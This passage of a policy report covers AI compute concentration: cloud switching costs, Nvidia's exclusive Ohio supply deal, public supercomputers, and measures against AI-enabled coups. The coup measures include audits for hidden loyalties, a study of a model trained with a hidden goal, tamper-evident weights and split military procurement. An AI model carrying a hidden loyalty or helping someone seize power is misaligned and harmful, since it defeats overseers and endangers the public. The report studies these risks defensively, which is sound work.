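The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) reports that its first review, in October, found that the two companies had taken steps but could do more. In November the CMA asked software developers for evidence about technical obstacles involving the systems that check who may use a service and Kubernetes, a tool for running programs across many servers. It has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, which would allow binding rules there.

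Cheaper switching helps small customers more than frontier developers. Suppose a developer wants to move 10 million gigabytes out of a cloud that charges five cents per gigabyte:

10,000,000 × $0.05 = $500,000

Anthropic has promised its three main cloud suppliers at least $276 billion. A rule that abolished egress fees would leave these commitments in place, and a developer that had adapted its software to one company's chips would still have to rewrite it to use another's.

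### Limits on exclusive supply

US antitrust law forbids exclusive contracts that shut competitors out of a large part of a market. Courts have seldom objected when that part was smaller than 30% to 40%. Whether Nvidia's 20-year exclusive right to supply the Ohio campus comes close depends on which year's market a court considers. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 22 GW of IT power:

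20 million ÷ 1.7 million × 1.9 GW ≈ 22 GW

The campus's 8 GW would be 36% of that. But the campus is not due to be finished until 2032, and if the world had 100 GW by then, it would be only 8% of the total.

Nvidia could argue that it would not have given its guarantee without exclusivity. That is a reason to allow some exclusivity, but not necessarily 20 years of it on the whole site. A regulator could ask that the exclusivity cover only the guaranteed buildings and end when the guarantee does.

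### Public compute

Governments can also widen access by paying for computers and sharing them among universities, public laboratories and small companies. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines government machines with capacity donated by companies. The EU and its member states own a network of supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips from the same generation as the H100.

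Both have announced much larger machines. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. The European Commission plans up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The table compares the systems with the full Abilene campus, at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Its figures are based on the assumption that each of these newer chips is 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

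| System | H100-equivalents | Share of Abilene | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, at its launch | About 5,000 | 0.5% | Running since 2024 |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 2.4% | Running since 2025 |
| Solstice | About 250,000 | 25% | Announced in 2025 |
| One EU gigafactory | About 250,000 | 25% | Planned |

JUPITER is too small to train a frontier model even if one team could use all of it. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is:

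24,000 × 989 trillion × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

California's law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Climate scientists, physicists and many others share the JUPITER supercomputer. A project that received 1% of the machine would have 240 chips, enough to load six copies of the open-weight model Kimi K3.

A gigafactory could train a model above California's threshold, but five together would have only about a fifth more compute than Abilene. At Abilene's prices, they would cost about $38 billion. The Commission has planned a €20 billion fund and expects private companies to invest as well, so the gigafactories may themselves be state-corporate partnerships whose private investors want a share of the capacity.

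Critics can fairly say that public programmes spend taxpayers' money on Nvidia's chips without creating a competitor to the leading developers. Marciniak has a more modest goal, which is for universities to have enough compute to test companies' claims and find risks without depending on those companies. Free cloud credits from the companies are a poor substitute because they can steer researchers towards subjects that suit the provider. A few hundred chips can support useful research on open-weight models and methods for auditing them, but they do not give outsiders access to companies' unreleased models.

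### Rules on the use of AI

In their study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules for developers, technical measures to enforce them, and a division of power among several institutions. Developers and governments have adopted parts of this, mostly voluntarily.

| Recommendation | What has been adopted |
|---|---|
| Train models to refuse to help anyone seize power | Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids it, even at Anthropic's own request; OpenAI's rules for its models contain more general limits |
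| Disclose the capabilities and risks of internal models | California requires summaries of some risk assessments |
| Protect whistleblowers | California protects staff who report catastrophic risks |
| Have independent experts audit models for hidden loyalties | Voluntary research, and a promise of outside reviews in the White House accord |
| Secure models against insiders, including executives | The EU's voluntary code of practice covers insiders in general |
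| Share dangerous capabilities with several independent bodies | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that it approves |
| Buy military AI from several developers | The Pentagon signed agreements with four in July 2025, by choice |
| Prevent one person from commanding too many AI weapons | A 2023 Pentagon directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but sets no limit per commander |

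#### Disclosure of internal models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to a binding rule on how companies use their own models internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from this use. They must also report serious incidents and publish a general safety plan.

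The Californian law requires narrower disclosure than Forethought wants. It does not make developers disclose who uses an internal model, for what purpose, or with how much compute, the information most likely to reveal that a few executives are using the model for themselves. The summaries required by the law go to one state office, whereas Forethought wants companies to share sensitive details with many of their employees, and with officials, outside auditors and legislators from all major parties, and to publish a version without the secrets.

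The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026. The law probably works better through publicity and whistleblowers than through fines.

#### Audits for hidden loyalties

An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty needs to do more than question the model. Forethought recommends giving auditors access to the model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code and records from its training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams and one fairly simple hidden goal are limited evidence, but the result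 supports Forethought's advice.

Developers can make tampering harder too. After training, they can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and store it in several places. This would expose a loyalty inserted later, but not one inserted during training. For the training itself, Forethought suggests dividing the work among teams and having several people review all the code. If three reviewers each had a 10% chance of joining a plot, and decided independently, the chance that all three would join is:

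0.1³ = 0.1%

An executive who chose the reviewers for their loyalty could make that chance far higher.

#### Refusing to help seize power

A rule against helping someone seize power is hard to write because many of the steps are legal. Lobbying is an ordinary part of politics, and a company might need a model without safeguards to test for dangerous abilities. Forethought suggests letting AI systems help with such work while keeping records, which people could later compare with the user's official duties. Reviewing many conversations together may reveal a suspicious pattern that isn't apparent in any one of them.

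Someone also has to decide what an unclear rule means. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, that person gains too much power. If it obeys a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on the text alone, someone may find a loophole. Forethought doesn't choose among these options, but recommends testing models on as many unusual cases as possible.

A leader planning to seize power could remove most of these safeguards. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can rewrite it, and training can produce a model that ignores it. Forethought accepts this but still expects safeguards to help. A leader cannot secretly cancel a contract with the government, and removing a well-established protection would alarm colleagues. Some leaders may also consider a coup only if they see an easy opportunity.

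#### Several military suppliers

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one has built a hidden loyalty into its systems. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all use the same developer's AI to design or operate their weapons, since that developer could then compromise all of them.

Buying military AI from enough suppliers to prevent a coup may be unrealistic. With three equal suppliers, each would provide a third of the armed forces' AI systems, but Davidson suggested that 10% might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. Keeping every supplier below 10% would take at least 11 suppliers, more than the number of frontier developers. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects a country only if the other systems, or soldiers, would resist. Forethought also proposes off-switches that work without the AI's cooperation, and commands that pass through many human officers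 or need approval from several officials.

Governments could use the same approach for civilian services, but established providers have an advantage there. According to Tech Policy Press, smaller British cloud companies told the CMA that public purchasing was a barrier to competition, and some said the largest providers had unfair access to ministers and senior officials.

### Conditions on land, power and tax relief

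Companies need permission from public authorities long before they switch on a data centre, which gives local people some power over projects they could never influence as customers. New Mexico, for example, refused land for a pipeline. Other authorities have set general conditions instead of deciding case by case.

Ohio's utility regulator approved special terms for large data centres in July 2025. New ones in AEP Ohio's area must pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A company that reserved 800 MW would have to pay for at least:

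85% × 800 MW = 680 MW

Afterwards, AEP Ohio's list of requested data centre connections fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the missing requests were probably speculative, so the drop overstates how much construction the rule prevented. The rule does protect households from paying for power lines that nobody uses. But a company with a long record of profits can make a 12-year commitment more easily than a new one, so the rule may also favour the largest firms.

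Ireland requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand. In Chile, an environmental court ordered officials to consider climate change when assessing a Google data centre in Cerrillos, part of Santiago, where residents were worried about water (Marciniak describes both cases). Google later said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design. Opponents there changed the company's plans for water use but did not affect what it would do with the computers.

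Local control usually extends only to the data centre itself. A county can set conditions on noise, roads, water, jobs and taxes, and it can refuse to help, but it has no general authority to regulate how a company trains models or whom it allows to use them. The people who agree to a data centre are also a tiny fraction of those its AI will affect.

A government that supplies land or money could ask for compute in return. One per cent of the Ohio campus would be 80 MW of IT power. At the number of chips per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, this would provide:

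80 MW × 1.02 million ÷ 824 MW ≈ 99,000 H100-equivalents

That is about four times JUPITER's capacity. If only one county demanded it, that county might lose the project to another, so such a condition would work better as a state or federal rule. Even then, the public would get computers but not access to OpenAI's models.

### Where these aims conflict

Wider access to AI makes a coup harder but can help criminals and hostile states, so Forethought recommends different levels of access for different abilities. It says developers should usually release skills in strategy and general office work to everyone, but give hacking skills to defenders first. They should not share weapons research widely, though several government bodies should oversee it.

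Giving a dangerous capability to a few organisations instead of one adds only a modest risk of a leak. Suppose each organisation that holds a model has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is 2% for one organisation, 10% for five and 33% for 20. If the others use the model on the developer's servers, they cannot leak the weights, but the developer can cut off their access. They also need enough compute to run the model at a useful scale.

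Competition law can hinder cooperation on safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and OpenAI delayed its newest model that month over safety concerns (Associated Press). Each company may lawfully delay its own products, but if the two agreed to delay together, a competition authority could treat the agreement as a cartel restricting supply, whatever their reasons.

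Developers face much less legal risk when they share information about security flaws or testing methods than when they agree on release dates. A government could permit a joint delay through a narrow antitrust exemption, or impose the same delay on every developer by law. Both options need oversight, because large companies might use safety standards to shut out newcomers that cannot afford to meet them.

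A regulator strong enough to control the largest AI companies would itself be very powerful. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the FTC's consumer investigation became public a day after technology leaders signed the White House accord on self-regulation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Investigators may have good reasons to question an evaluator, but a government could use the same powers to silence critics of an AI company it favoured.

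Forethought proposes reducing this danger by dividing oversight among ministries, legislators, courts and independent experts. That works only if they have separate sources of information. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Forethought also recommends that legislators have their own technical staff, which would help them question what such witnesses tell them.
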